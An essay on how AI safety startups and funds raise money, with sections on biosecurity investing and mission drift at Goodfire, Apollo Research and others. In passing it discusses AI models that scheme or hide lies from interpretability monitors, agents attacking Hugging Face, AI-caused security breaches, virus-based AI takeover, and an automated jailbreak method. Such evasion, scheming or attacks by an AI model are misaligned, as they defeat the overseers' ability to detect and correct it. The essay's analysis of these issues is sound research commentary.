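The best evidence for the claim is that *Funding* listed Lionheart and Mythos as not accepting applications in March 2026, but it listed Catalyze Impact, Seldon and the UK AI Security Institute the same way, and all three were still operating. A fund may stop taking applications because it has spent its money, is raising more or prefers to find companies through people it knows. The directory usually says so when an organisation seems to have stopped working. It describes one platform as "no longer active" and notes that Lightspeed Grants has been inactive since 2023.

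Lionheart certainly hadn't shut down. It filed an amended notice for part of its second fund in April, according to Pipeline Road (2026), and was reported in May to have raised $10 million. Mythos's status is less certain, because its listing could equally mean that it had shut down or that it was fully invested.

The directory lists seven of its ten venture investors as accepting applications. The ten include the Astera Foundation but not Halcyon, which the directory classes as an incubator and which was also accepting applications. Together with the second funds at Juniper and Lionheart, these listings make it unlikely that venture investors had generally pulled back by early 2026. They are weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, since the Long-Term Future Fund was also accepting applications in March and EA Funds closed it later that year.

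The claim may have come partly from that closure, although the Long-Term Future Fund made grants and was never a venture fund. The word "closed" could also have caused confusion. Private Equity International's *Juniper Ventures overview* lists one of Juniper's funds as "closed" in January 2026. In venture capital, a closed fund has finished raising money, which is a sign of success. The same page shows another Juniper fund, opened in October 2025, still looking for investors.

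### What could make a fund close

Venture funds rarely shut suddenly because managers have to look after a fund's shares until they can sell them, which often takes ten years or more. A failed firm usually stops making new investments and never raises another fund, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what went wrong.

If there were too few AI safety companies, a fund would invest its money slowly or start investing in other fields. Several of these funds do invest in other fields, but most planned to from the beginning. Mythos was willing to back stone-carving robots when it launched, so its later investment in fusion doesn't show that it had run out of safety companies to fund. Better evidence of a shortage would be a manager who raised a dedicated safety fund and then told limited partners that they couldn't find enough companies to invest in.

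A fund that can't raise more money has the opposite problem of turning down companies it would like to back. This seems a more realistic danger for Lionheart and Mythos than for Anthology, which gets its money from an established venture firm. Tallinn has pointed out that most investors assume a successful startup is good for the world, and that it is harder to raise money from them if you admit that some of your companies might do more harm than good. A manager who takes AI risk seriously may have to admit this.

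Poor returns would also prevent a firm from raising another fund, but it's too early to judge most of these funds. Juniper, Mythos and the Safe AI Fund all started in or after 2023, and early-stage companies often take more than five years to reach an exit. The funds' records probably consist mostly of paper gains. If Mythos owned 1% of Goodfire when Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion, that share would have been worth $12.5 million, almost as much as the whole fund. Mythos could then have an excellent record without having returned any money from Goodfire to its investors.

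Small firms are also vulnerable when someone leaves. Juniper's filing names two managing members, Griff Bohm and Nick Fitz. The Safe AI Fund offers founders Ralston's time and contacts, so losing him would change the fund greatly. Limited partners often have the right to stop new investments if a named manager leaves. A fund could therefore stop investing even with plenty of money and good companies to choose from.

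### When general investors want the same company

A safety fund can also lose good companies to investors with no particular interest in safety. AI startups raised $211 billion of venture capital in 2025, up 85% from the year before and more than half of the world total, according to SoftBank. Any safety company with a convincing commercial product can now ask many such investors for money.

Straiker, which makes security software for AI agents, raised $64 million in June 2026. *The VCs betting founders need a village not blank check* (Garfinkle, 2026) lists Bain Capital Ventures, Lightspeed and the venture arms of Citi and the software company Workday among its investors. None of the ten investors above was among those named. The round was more than twice the size of Juniper's second fund.

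This competition can be good or bad for a safety fund, depending on when it starts. If general investors become interested before the fund has bought its shares, and push a startup's price from $10 million to $30 million, the fund's $1 million buys 3.3% of the company instead of 10%. Three more rounds would dilute that 3.3% to 1.7%. If this happened with all 20 companies, the fund would need exits of about $4.4 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

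If general investors back a safety company later, they help the dedicated fund that invested early, because they pay for the company's growth and raise the value of the fund's shares. A dedicated fund's best chance of making money is to recognise a good safety company a year or two before everyone else does. Its expertise helps it do this, but the fund makes money only if the company later appeals to people without that expertise.

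Even then, a small fund can't keep its share for long. To keep a 5% stake in Goodfire through the company's $150 million round, an investor would have had to buy 5% of the new shares for $7.5 million, which is more than a third of what the $25 million fund has available to invest. A separate vehicle like the one Juniper set up for Axiom lets a firm buy more of a promising company without using the main fund's money, but the firm has to find investors for the vehicle quickly, and the company has to agree to the investment.

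A safety fund's money makes the most difference to companies that general investors turn down, such as one with a valuable product but only six possible customers. Those companies are also the least likely to provide a $600 million exit. I think this conflict is a bigger problem for dedicated funds than any closures so far.

### Jaan Tallinn's policy

Tallinn has partly avoided the conflict by investing his own money in AI companies, whether or not they make safety products. Roughly, his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He told Semafor in 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). By then he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind, and had led Anthropic's $124 million Series A.

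The policy has two possible benefits. An investor concerned about safety might influence the company, and the profits go to safety work instead of to someone with no interest in it. Investing does the least harm when the company could easily have raised the money elsewhere, because the investment then doesn't help the company grow faster. Anthropic probably had other options in 2021, since venture investors were already interested in AI. But a company with plenty of willing investors has less reason to listen to any one of them.

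Critics object that an investment looks like an endorsement. When someone known for warning about AI puts money into an AI company, talented engineers may conclude it is safe to work there. The investor may also find it awkward to criticise the company later. At least one potential investor turned Anthropic down largely because investing would signal approval. One critic suggested Tallinn should publish any concerns about a company before he invests, so that prospective employees can consider them.

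Tallinn has said that the signal of approval worried him too, but that it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. He was also concerned that creating another AI lab would add to the competition. Despite his investment, he said in the Semafor interview that he was disappointed that Anthropic hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and that he wasn't sure anyone should be building such dangerous systems.

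He was much less positive about influence, saying "Plan A failed". In a 2026 interview on the Manifold podcast, he said that individual shareholders had less and less say as Anthropic grew, and that it now made decisions so fast that he found them hard to follow from outside San Francisco. When the host asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to hold back its Mythos model, he said he hadn't, at least not directly.

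The money from Tallinn's stake in Anthropic may matter more. The podcast's host put the stake at about $10 billion, a figure he got from an AI and warned could be completely wrong. Tallinn didn't confirm it. If it's right and Tallinn gave the money away over ten years, that would be $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in 2026. He would have to sell the shares first. Until he does, the amount available for safety depends on the success of Anthropic, which he thinks may be too dangerous to exist.

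An ordinary fund manager couldn't copy this policy at nearly the same scale. If the $25 million fund returned $75 million, its managers' 20% share of the $50 million profit would be $10 million. They could give all of that to safety research, but the rest would belong to their limited partners.

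## Why safety-minded investors are backing biosecurity companies

Investors who worry about AI can also back companies that would make an AI-assisted attack less damaging. One field that attracts them is biosecurity, the work of preventing, detecting and withstanding dangerous biological events, including deliberate attacks. When Coefficient Giving called for biosecurity proposals in 2026, one reason it gave was that AI could make it easier for people to develop biological weapons. A company that sells vaccines or detects outbreaks could therefore reduce the risk from AI, and it might find customers more easily than a company whose tools only AI researchers need.

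Some safety-minded investors have backed biosecurity companies. People sometimes say they moved there from AI safety because biosecurity is an easier business, but it's less clear that any of them moved, or that the business is much easier.

### Has any fund left AI safety?

No manager appears to have publicly described moving a fund from AI safety to biosecurity. Juniper Ventures still concentrates on AI assurance, according to its page at MATS, and Ralston's Safe AI Fund has included disease detection from the start.

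Several investors have a remit that covers both AI safety and biosecurity. One is Halcyon, which invested in the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. Halcyon's biosecurity interests include DNA screening, better protective equipment and tests of whether AI models could help design dangerous organisms, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. McCormick, its founder, left general venture capital for AI safety. The Delphi Podcast describes his approach to biosecurity and cyber risk as "defense in depth". This is a reason to back biosecurity alongside AI safety, because if one layer of protection fails, another may still work.

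Some grantmakers and training programmes also combine AI safety and biosecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats. Pivotal, best known for its AI safety fellowships, branched into biosecurity in 2026, but it trains researchers rather than investing in companies.

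The rest of the money comes from investors who never specialised in AI safety. Founders Fund, Lux Capital and Cerberus Ventures each backed Valthos or Red Queen Bio, the two best-known biosecurity startups. Paladin Capital Group, a security investor, lists biosecurity alongside cybersecurity and AI in its investment strategy.

By September 2026, the biosecurity startups Valthos and Red Queen Bio had announced $66 million in funding between them. Straiker, which secures AI agents, raised almost as much in a single round that June. These two biosecurity startups have not taken much money away from AI safety, though there are others.

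### Valthos

Valthos, a New York software company, came out of stealth in October 2025 with $30 million from OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital, according to OECD's *OpenAI Invests in Valthos to Counter AI-Driven Biosecurity Threats* (2025). It had nine employees at the time, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*.

Valthos's software combines biological data from governments and companies, including air and wastewater measurements, and uses AI to identify new threats. If an unfamiliar virus turned up in the sewage of three cities, officials would want to know quickly whether it was dangerous and whether existing drugs would work against it. Valthos is also developing AI that updates the designs of drugs and vaccines as a threat changes, and plans to have pharmaceutical companies make and distribute them, according to *OpenAI backs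 biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding*.

Valthos works with government and life sciences organisations, according to Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025). Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to run the life sciences division of Palantir, which sells data software to governments, and wants to use what she learned there. But Palantir built its government business while American homeland security spending was rising from $16 billion to $69 billion after the September 2001 attacks, and biodefence spending isn't growing like that.

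McMahon's co-founder, van Stekelenburg, was a venture partner at Lux who had been looking for a biodefence company to back before helping to start one. So at least one investor had trouble finding companies in biodefence, as others have in AI safety. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for BlueDot Impact, also says that ways to reduce biological risk exist but the teams to put them into practice do not. An AI safety fund that moved into biosecurity because it found too few companies to back might have the same problem there.

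Valthos doesn't seem to have named a customer or announced more funding since its launch. That isn't strong evidence of trouble, because government sales are slow and a defence agency may want to keep its purchases secret.

### Red Queen Bio

Red Queen Bio came out of HelixNano, a biotechnology company that Hannu Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko had been building since 2016. While working with OpenAI, they saw AI models invent new laboratory methods. They concluded that AI would eventually be very good at designing drugs and that the same ability could produce very dangerous viruses. In November 2025 they announced a $15 million seed round led by OpenAI, with Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years and Halcyon Futures, according to TechInformed.

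*OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since raised its total funding to $36 million. It designs antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. The company uses AI to propose designs, produces them in laboratory cells, and feeds the test results back into its models. Eroshenko wants the antibodies to bind so tightly that each patient needs a smaller dose. If a dose were ten times smaller, the same factory could protect ten times as many people.

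Red Queen Bio's first targets are bird flu and other influenza viruses, and its first clinical trials should start in 2027. Coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox come later. The company therefore has no approved drug to sell and probably won't for years.

At the launch, the founders admitted that they still had to find a business model. They think government biodefence budgets can't grow as fast as AI, so some of the money has to come from the AI industry, perhaps through something like catastrophe insurance. They also expect AI investors to refuse an unpriced risk as large as COVID.

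Large investors have a financial reason to reduce pandemic risk. If a pandemic would cost a pension fund $100 billion, reducing the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points is worth $10 million to the fund. But every other investor would benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Red Queen Bio needs a way to make them all pay, such as a law or an insurance requirement, and its founders say they are discussing incentives with policymakers.

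### OpenAI's several roles

OpenAI, which builds models that might help someone make a biological weapon, is Red Queen Bio's lead investor. It worked with the startup's founders at HelixNano. Red Queen Bio's law firm, Goodwin (2025), says the startup partners with frontier labs, so OpenAI could also become a customer.

These roles could conflict. Suppose Red Queen Bio discovered that OpenAI's next model made it much easier to design a virus. A public warning might delay a profitable release by the startup's largest known backer. OpenAI could also point to its investment as evidence that it takes biological risk seriously, even if the startup achieved little.

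The founders respond that Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation whose governance puts its mission ahead of any single partnership. They also promised to collaborate with other labs and governments, which would make the company less dependent on OpenAI. But they didn't explain at the launch who could overrule OpenAI in a dispute, which depends on things such as board seats and voting rights.

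A critic on LessWrong accused Red Queen Bio of replying to questions on social media without answering the important ones. The critic wanted to know more about its laboratory security and what its AI systems could do without supervision. Others thought the founders could reasonably avoid arguing with someone who was publicly attacking them, and that it would be perverse to punish people for noticing a danger and trying to fix it. The company now says it never makes or isolates dangerous pathogens and never does dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. This answers one of the safety questions but doesn't address the conflict of interest.

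There is also a good argument for OpenAI's investment. A company that creates a risk for other people should help pay to reduce it, and few do so voluntarily. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) describes the investment as part of a wider effort by OpenAI to back startups that contain the risks of AI. The amounts are small, though. Even if OpenAI had provided the whole $15 million, that would have been 0.003% of its $500 billion valuation at the time.

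### Governments as customers

Governments already buy biosecurity, which is its biggest commercial advantage over AI safety. The American military's chemical and biological defence programme requested $1.61 billion for the 2026 financial year, more than half of what Gartner expects the world to spend on software for securing AI in 2026.

A government may also pay before a product is ready. BARDA, an American agency that supports the development of drugs and vaccines for emergencies, gave Red Queen Therapeutics (a different company from Red Queen Bio) a contract for early work on a flu drug. Apple Tree Partners (2024) put $55 million of venture capital into the same company. No equally established agency pays startups to develop protection against misaligned AI.

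But government demand depends on politics. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting BARDA's budget by $361 million, about 36%, and taking $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys finished products. Congress rejected those cuts and slightly increased both budgets. The administration did withdraw $500 million from BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines against respiratory viruses. A startup relying on one of those projects could have lost its main customer even though BARDA's overall budget rose.

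Some investors may be betting that another attack or pandemic will increase spending. American biodefence spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to $4 billion in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed several people, and reached nearly $8 billion in 2005. If an event that would cause a similar increase has a 5% chance each year, the chance of at least one is 40% during the life of a ten-year fund, but only 14% during the three years that a startup might survive on its seed money.

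The new money might also go to other companies. After 2001, a lot of the new money paid for protection against anthrax, and for a decade nearly half the budget of the national emergency stockpile went to one company's anthrax vaccine. Red Queen Bio would be in a good position after a flu pandemic, but after a different attack, governments might buy something it doesn't make.

Even a long government contract may be too small for a venture fund. The Biotech Times' *ATCC wins $99m DOW contract to manage military medical countermeasures* (2026) describes a ten-year agreement, worth about $10 million a year, to manage vaccines and drugs for the American military. A startup with that revenue might sell for $100 million if a buyer paid ten times its annual sales, but the $25 million fund in the earlier example needed two exits of $600 million each. The contract went to ATCC, a long-established nonprofit,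 so startups can't assume they will win this kind of work.

Like AI safety, biosecurity relies on donors for work that no government or business will pay for. In *Transcript*, Kaufman (2026) describes how a pandemic early-warning system at the nonprofit SecureBio grew from an idea into a working service. He first read about the idea in a list that a philanthropic grantmaker helped write. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million.

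### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, but only a third of that is government funding:

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
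| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

The lab can't use credits to pay salaries or buy a startup's product. Credits also cost the AI companies less than their face value if the companies normally charge more for a model than it costs to run. Credits are still useful, because the lab would otherwise have to spend some of its cash on AI.

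The government announced research partnerships for the lab but no plans to buy from startups. If the lab spent its £100 million over five years and used a quarter of it to buy startups' products, that would be £5 million a year, which could support one or two small companies. If the lab does all the work itself, it might take customers from startups. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, and its work on early detection sounds similar to Valthos's. British agencies may not want to pay Valthos if they can get similar tools from the lab for free.

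The policy researcher Richard Moulange complained in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that people who want to speed up defensive technology had catchy slogans but hadn't worked out what governments should do. The new lab is a concrete step, but a promise to buy the first product that meets a published standard would be more useful for startups, because a founder could show it to investors as evidence of demand.

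### Testing, medicine and physical products

Buyers can test some biosecurity products more easily than most protections against future AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can use screening software to check for dangerous requests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A screening startup can run such a test and show customers the result, whereas a startup that wants to detect deception in future AI models has to guess what those models will be like.

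A good test result doesn't guarantee many sales. Aclid, which sells DNA screening, raised a $4 million seed round and serves a market of perhaps a few dozen DNA companies. That market also depends on regulation. A 2024 US policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, but they hadn't done so by February 2026.

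It is also hard to test whether a product would work in a real attack. BioWatch, a programme that checks the air in American cities, has run more than 7 million tests since the anthrax attacks and reported 149 detections, all of microbes that occur naturally. Those figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect a deliberate release. A company selling protection against a rare AI catastrophe has a similar difficulty.

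Biosecurity companies could earn income from ordinary medicine in years without an attack. Flu kills people every winter, so hospitals might buy a good flu antibody even if nobody released an engineered virus. As part of this approach, Red Queen Therapeutics is developing treatments for people with weakened immune systems. Some AI safety companies have a similar advantage. Apollo Research's monitoring tool, for example, is useful to ordinary businesses, but it's harder to think of an everyday use for a method of verifying an AI treaty.

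But drug development is slow and expensive. In the earlier example, a fund that bought 10% of a company had about 5% left after three more funding rounds. A drug company might need five, which would leave the fund with 3.3%. Suppose the fund put $1 million into each of ten such companies and only one succeeded. To triple the fund's $10 million, that company would have to sell for about $915 million, compared with $586 million if it had needed only three rounds.

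Masks and air filters don't need clinical trials, and they would probably still work if AI became much better at designing viruses. This makes their safety benefit more predictable than that of a monitor built for today's AI models. But Scharfman and Strahle point out that physical defences don't improve or expand as quickly as computing. A mask factory may also be a poor venture investment if buyers choose the cheapest mask. *biodefense biologics bombs*, an essay aimed at venture capitalists, presents biodefence as a neglected market but says some of the work suits venture capital better than the rest.

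### Does biosecurity avoid speeding up AI?

A safety-minded investor may prefer biosecurity because a better mask or vaccine doesn't make AI more capable. That is an advantage over training environments or tools for managing thousands of AI agents, but it doesn't apply equally to every biosecurity company.

Red Queen Bio's founders think defences can keep up with AI only by using the most capable models. They plan to combine those models with automated laboratories and reinforcement learning so that the company's work improves as AI does, an approach they call "defensive co-scaling". The work could also help attackers if it taught general-purpose models more about biology. That risk depends on which models the company trains and who else can use them.

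An investor can ask about both. A specialised model that designs flu antibodies and never leaves the company's computers is much less worrying than training data that a lab adds to its next public model. An air filter manufacturer doesn't raise this question.

### What biosecurity can't protect against

Work on understanding and controlling AI would still be necessary even if biosecurity were perfect. Better vaccines would not stop an AI system from hiding its goals, sabotaging research or breaking into other computers, and they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

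Biosecurity could help against a misaligned AI, because it might try to start a pandemic. If a third of possible AI takeovers involved a virus, and better defences stopped half of those, they would prevent at most one takeover in six. The benefit would be smaller if the AI could recognise that a virus was likely to fail and choose another method.

The benefit against human attackers depends on how much AI helps them. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Of those who could use leading AI models from 2025, 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was too small to mean much. But AI has improved since then, and Scharfman and Strahle report that models can now outperform experts on tests of laboratory problem-solving. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Moulange argued that the field had worried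 too much about novices and invested too little in defensive technology.

An investment in biosecurity takes money from AI safety only if the investor would otherwise have backed AI safety. Founders Fund and Lux probably wouldn't have spent that money on detecting deceptive AI. Halcyon might have, since it invests in both fields. If a dedicated AI safety fund did move to biosecurity, companies that work on misaligned AI and have only a handful of possible customers would be the most likely to suffer, because they already struggle to attract other investors.

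## Whether funded companies keep their safety mission

A safety company that finds investors and customers may still stop working on safety. This can happen through mission drift, a gradual move from the company's founding purpose towards whatever earns or raises money. Each step can look sensible at the time, so a company can drift without anyone deciding to give up its original purpose.

### How a company drifts

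A hypothetical startup sells a checking system for AI agents. A person or a second model has to approve any risky action, which makes the agents a fifth slower. The founders approach 40 businesses, and three sign contracts for $200,000 a year each. Most of the others would rather have a tool that shows why their agents get stuck. The founders build one, and within a year it brings in $4 million, compared with $600,000 from the checking system.

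The company raises its Series A because of the new tool. Its investors expect revenue to triple, and the checking system can't bring in that much, so the founders hire salespeople and engineers who are good at making agents faster. Soon only four of the 40 staff work on checking. Most of the others think the company's purpose is to make agents productive, because that is what it was doing when they joined. The founders tell themselves that reliable agents are safer, or that the profits will pay for safety research later. They may believe it, but their company now mostly helps businesses use more AI.

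A commenter on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, described a similar path in which a company offers a safer but more expensive product, customers won't pay extra, and the company turns to something that speeds up AI. The commenter warned readers who think they would never do this that it is very easy to fool yourself. The founder's alternative is to dismiss employees and tell investors, who are often friends and family, that their money has been lost.

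Changing the product isn't always a mistake. In their BlueDot essay, Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby call mission drift "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a bad idea. If the checking system had never stopped a dangerous action, dropping it would have done no harm. But the founders can't learn from sales whether it had, because sales reflect only what the system is worth to the buyer.

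### AE Studio's case for safety startups

*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, published by AE Studio in 2024, acknowledges that a company can drift gradually from alignment into capabilities work without noticing. Like other defenders of safety startups, AE Studio thinks a few small companies would add almost nothing to capabilities. One co-author guessed that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% and probably halves progress on safety. If so, restraint would not be worthwhile, but the co-author admitted that such effects are hard to estimate.

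AE Studio also thinks investors will pay for ambitious experiments that existing organisations are too cautious to try. Its example is OpenAI, which never gave its safety team the resources it promised. AE Studio adds that a founder can take on a small part of the alignment problem and let customers judge the results when the whole problem is too big for anyone to see progress. It concedes in a footnote that such a founder relies on society's view of reality rather than reality itself. This is a serious weakness if society underestimates the danger.

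The argument depends on customers eventually preferring aligned systems. The startup with the checking system might agree that they will and still run out of money before that happens.

AE Studio wrote in the comments that the biggest opportunities often have the lowest chance of success. A commenter objected that many founders naively copy the risk appetite of investors who own shares in many companies. Suppose a founder can choose between a 10% chance of building a $1 billion company and a 60% chance of building a $100 million one. The first plan is worth more on average, $100 million against $60 million, and an investor with 20 such companies has an 88% chance of at least one success. But the founder has only one company and a 90% chance of getting nothing. The second plan is also six times as likely to produce a working safety product, so the first is better for safety only if its success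 would do more than six times as much good.

The same commenter worried about "regressional Goodhart", a problem that arises when people choose by an imperfect measure. If founders compare 50 safety ideas and pick the one that most impresses investors, that idea will probably be better at impressing investors than at making AI safe. AE Studio agreed that this was a danger but hoped that investors interested in safety would think further ahead than most. Those investors can help only while they can afford to lead the company's next funding round, and most dedicated safety funds are too small to lead a large one.

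### Five companies

Five companies show how differently this can turn out. The table gives their legal forms and funding.

| Company | Legal form | Money from investors | Who uses its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | $207 million in three rounds | Research institutes, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit project, then a public benefit corporation from 2026 | A seed round of undisclosed size | AI labs and companies that use AI agents |
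| Elicit | Nonprofit project, then a public benefit corporation from 2023 | $31 million by early 2025 | Scientists and drug companies |
| Conjecture | Ordinary company | Venture funding | Businesses |
| Robust Intelligence | Ordinary company until Cisco bought it in 2024 | About $44 million | Large businesses |

### Goodfire

Goodfire was founded in 2024 to work out what happens inside AI models. The company said on an older version of its website that it was "enabling a safe transition into a post-AGI world", whereas on a newer one it says it wants AI that can be "understood, debugged, and shaped like software". The new wording would appeal to more customers, but a slogan is weak evidence of what a company's researchers are doing.

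Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round and then a $50 million Series A, which Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* dates the Series A to less than a year after the company's founding. Goodfire raised a $150 million Series B in February 2026. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names B Capital as the lead investor and lists Juniper Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt among the others.

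Goodfire reported then that it had used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations and had found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. The Alzheimer's work could be very valuable, but it does little to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. Later work is closer to the founding aim. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had traced a model's unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it.

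Critics are most worried about Goodfire's plan to use interpretability while training models. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and a detector that reads its inner workings catches 90 of them. A lab then trains the model to avoid setting off the detector, until the detector catches only five. The model may now tell about six lies, or it may still tell 100 and have learned to hide 95 of them. The lab can't tell which has happened unless it has kept a second detector out of training.

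*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, warns that training against an interpretability method eventually makes the method worse. It notes that Goodfire's approach differs from punishing a model for bad thoughts. Goodfire breaks each change that training would make into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, but the post leaves open whether this avoids the problem. Another interpretability researcher defended studying such methods because nobody knows how much damage they do, and thought that repeatedly retraining the detector would be more dangerous than leaving it fixed.

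Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, told critics that he would support using the technique in a frontier model only if someone found a strong solution to this problem. He also promised that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. He thought the leading labs were very unlikely to become its main customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and a lab paying an enormous price would have good reason to copy the method and drop Goodfire. A critic replied that a lab would be more likely to buy Goodfire itself.

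OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A sale at $5 billion would have given the Series B investors about four times their money within a year. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire's investors can't easily force a sale. It is weaker evidence that the founders were protecting the safety mission, because founders who hoped for $20 billion would also have refused.

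In November, Goodfire agreed to send researchers to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire's main job is to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Goodfire's founders could reasonably see this as the mission succeeding, since OpenAI's models are much more likely to be dangerous than a hospital's. But better control over training could also help OpenAI build more capable models sooner, so Goodfire may be speeding up AI even if it has kept its purpose.

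### Apollo Research

Apollo Research has kept the same focus despite changing its legal form. In its first annual review, Apollo Research (2024) said it focused on "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that only appear to share people's goals. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* still puts this problem first, but now calls it scheming. In between, Apollo published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, and worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming.

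When it became a company, Apollo bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also created a separate product team. Apollo Research says donors still pay for some of the research and governance work, so those teams don't depend entirely on whether the monitoring product sells. More investors wanted to join the seed round than Apollo had room for, so it could choose ones that supported its mission, including Juniper and Macroscopic.

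Apollo Research is also working inside OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months there investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The staff will look at training, testing and OpenAI's own use of its models, and publish two reports.

By 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo had publicly said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An evaluator that cared mostly about keeping OpenAI happy would probably have stayed quiet, but complaining didn't get Apollo the access.

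Other nonprofits have become companies for more practical reasons. Luthien, the Catalyze organisation that makes software for controlling untrustworthy AI, said it converted partly because its accelerator, Seldon, accepted only for-profits in its second batch. It also said that grants took too long and that it was still waiting for American tax authorities to approve its charitable status.

### Elicit, Conjecture and Robust Intelligence

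Ought, a nonprofit, studied how to break hard questions into steps people could check. It thought people might then be able to supervise AI that was better than them at the whole task. Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers, and turned it into a separate company in 2023.

Elicit's customers pay for faster and more accurate literature reviews. Its founders can argue that AI which shows its reasoning is safer than AI trained only to give answers people like, and that better reasoning will help society deal with AI. But a drug company reviewing clinical trials doesn't need to care about either argument. Elicit could sell almost exactly the same product even if no one there still thought about catastrophe, so it would be hard to spot drift from its safety mission.

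Conjecture started in London in 2022 and planned to pay for alignment research by selling products, one of which was a transcription tool. Several of its founders came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built openly available language models. The company published research on interpretability, then moved in 2023 to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI from parts that reason in ways people can follow.

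Conjecture's research plan changed a lot, but its chief executive, Connor Leahy, remained concerned about catastrophe and became a prominent campaigner for strict limits on AI development. A transcription tool contributes to safety only by raising money, so it helps only if it earns more than the researchers' time it uses is worth.

Robust Intelligence, founded in 2019, tested businesses' AI models for errors and weaknesses. In 2023 its researchers helped publish an automated method for finding ways around a chatbot's safeguards. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, bought the company in 2024 and used its technology in a product called AI Defense.

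Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence let the technology reach far more businesses than a startup could have. Robust Intelligence wasn't founded to prevent catastrophe, so the sale hardly changed its mission. But if it had been founded for that purpose, Cisco would have had no obligation to continue the work.

One commenter on AE Studio's essay expected large AI companies to be the natural buyers of alignment startups. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could arrive in as little as three to five years, those companies may soon be desperate for people who understand alignment. The commenter also saw a drawback, because a startup hoping to sell its discoveries has a reason not to publish them all. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire supports the prediction about buyers.

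### Anthropic

Even people who agree on almost everything else about AI safety disagree about Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to do safety research on the most capable models, and it now builds some of the most capable models itself.

The best argument for a safety-focused lab is that, if it succeeds, it can change what other labs do. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo and Goodfire gained access to OpenAI soon afterwards, though less than Altman had promised. A nonprofit can recommend such a policy but can't adopt it first, because it has no frontier models for evaluators to examine. One contributor to BlueDot's essay also credits Anthropic with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous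 weapons and mass surveillance.

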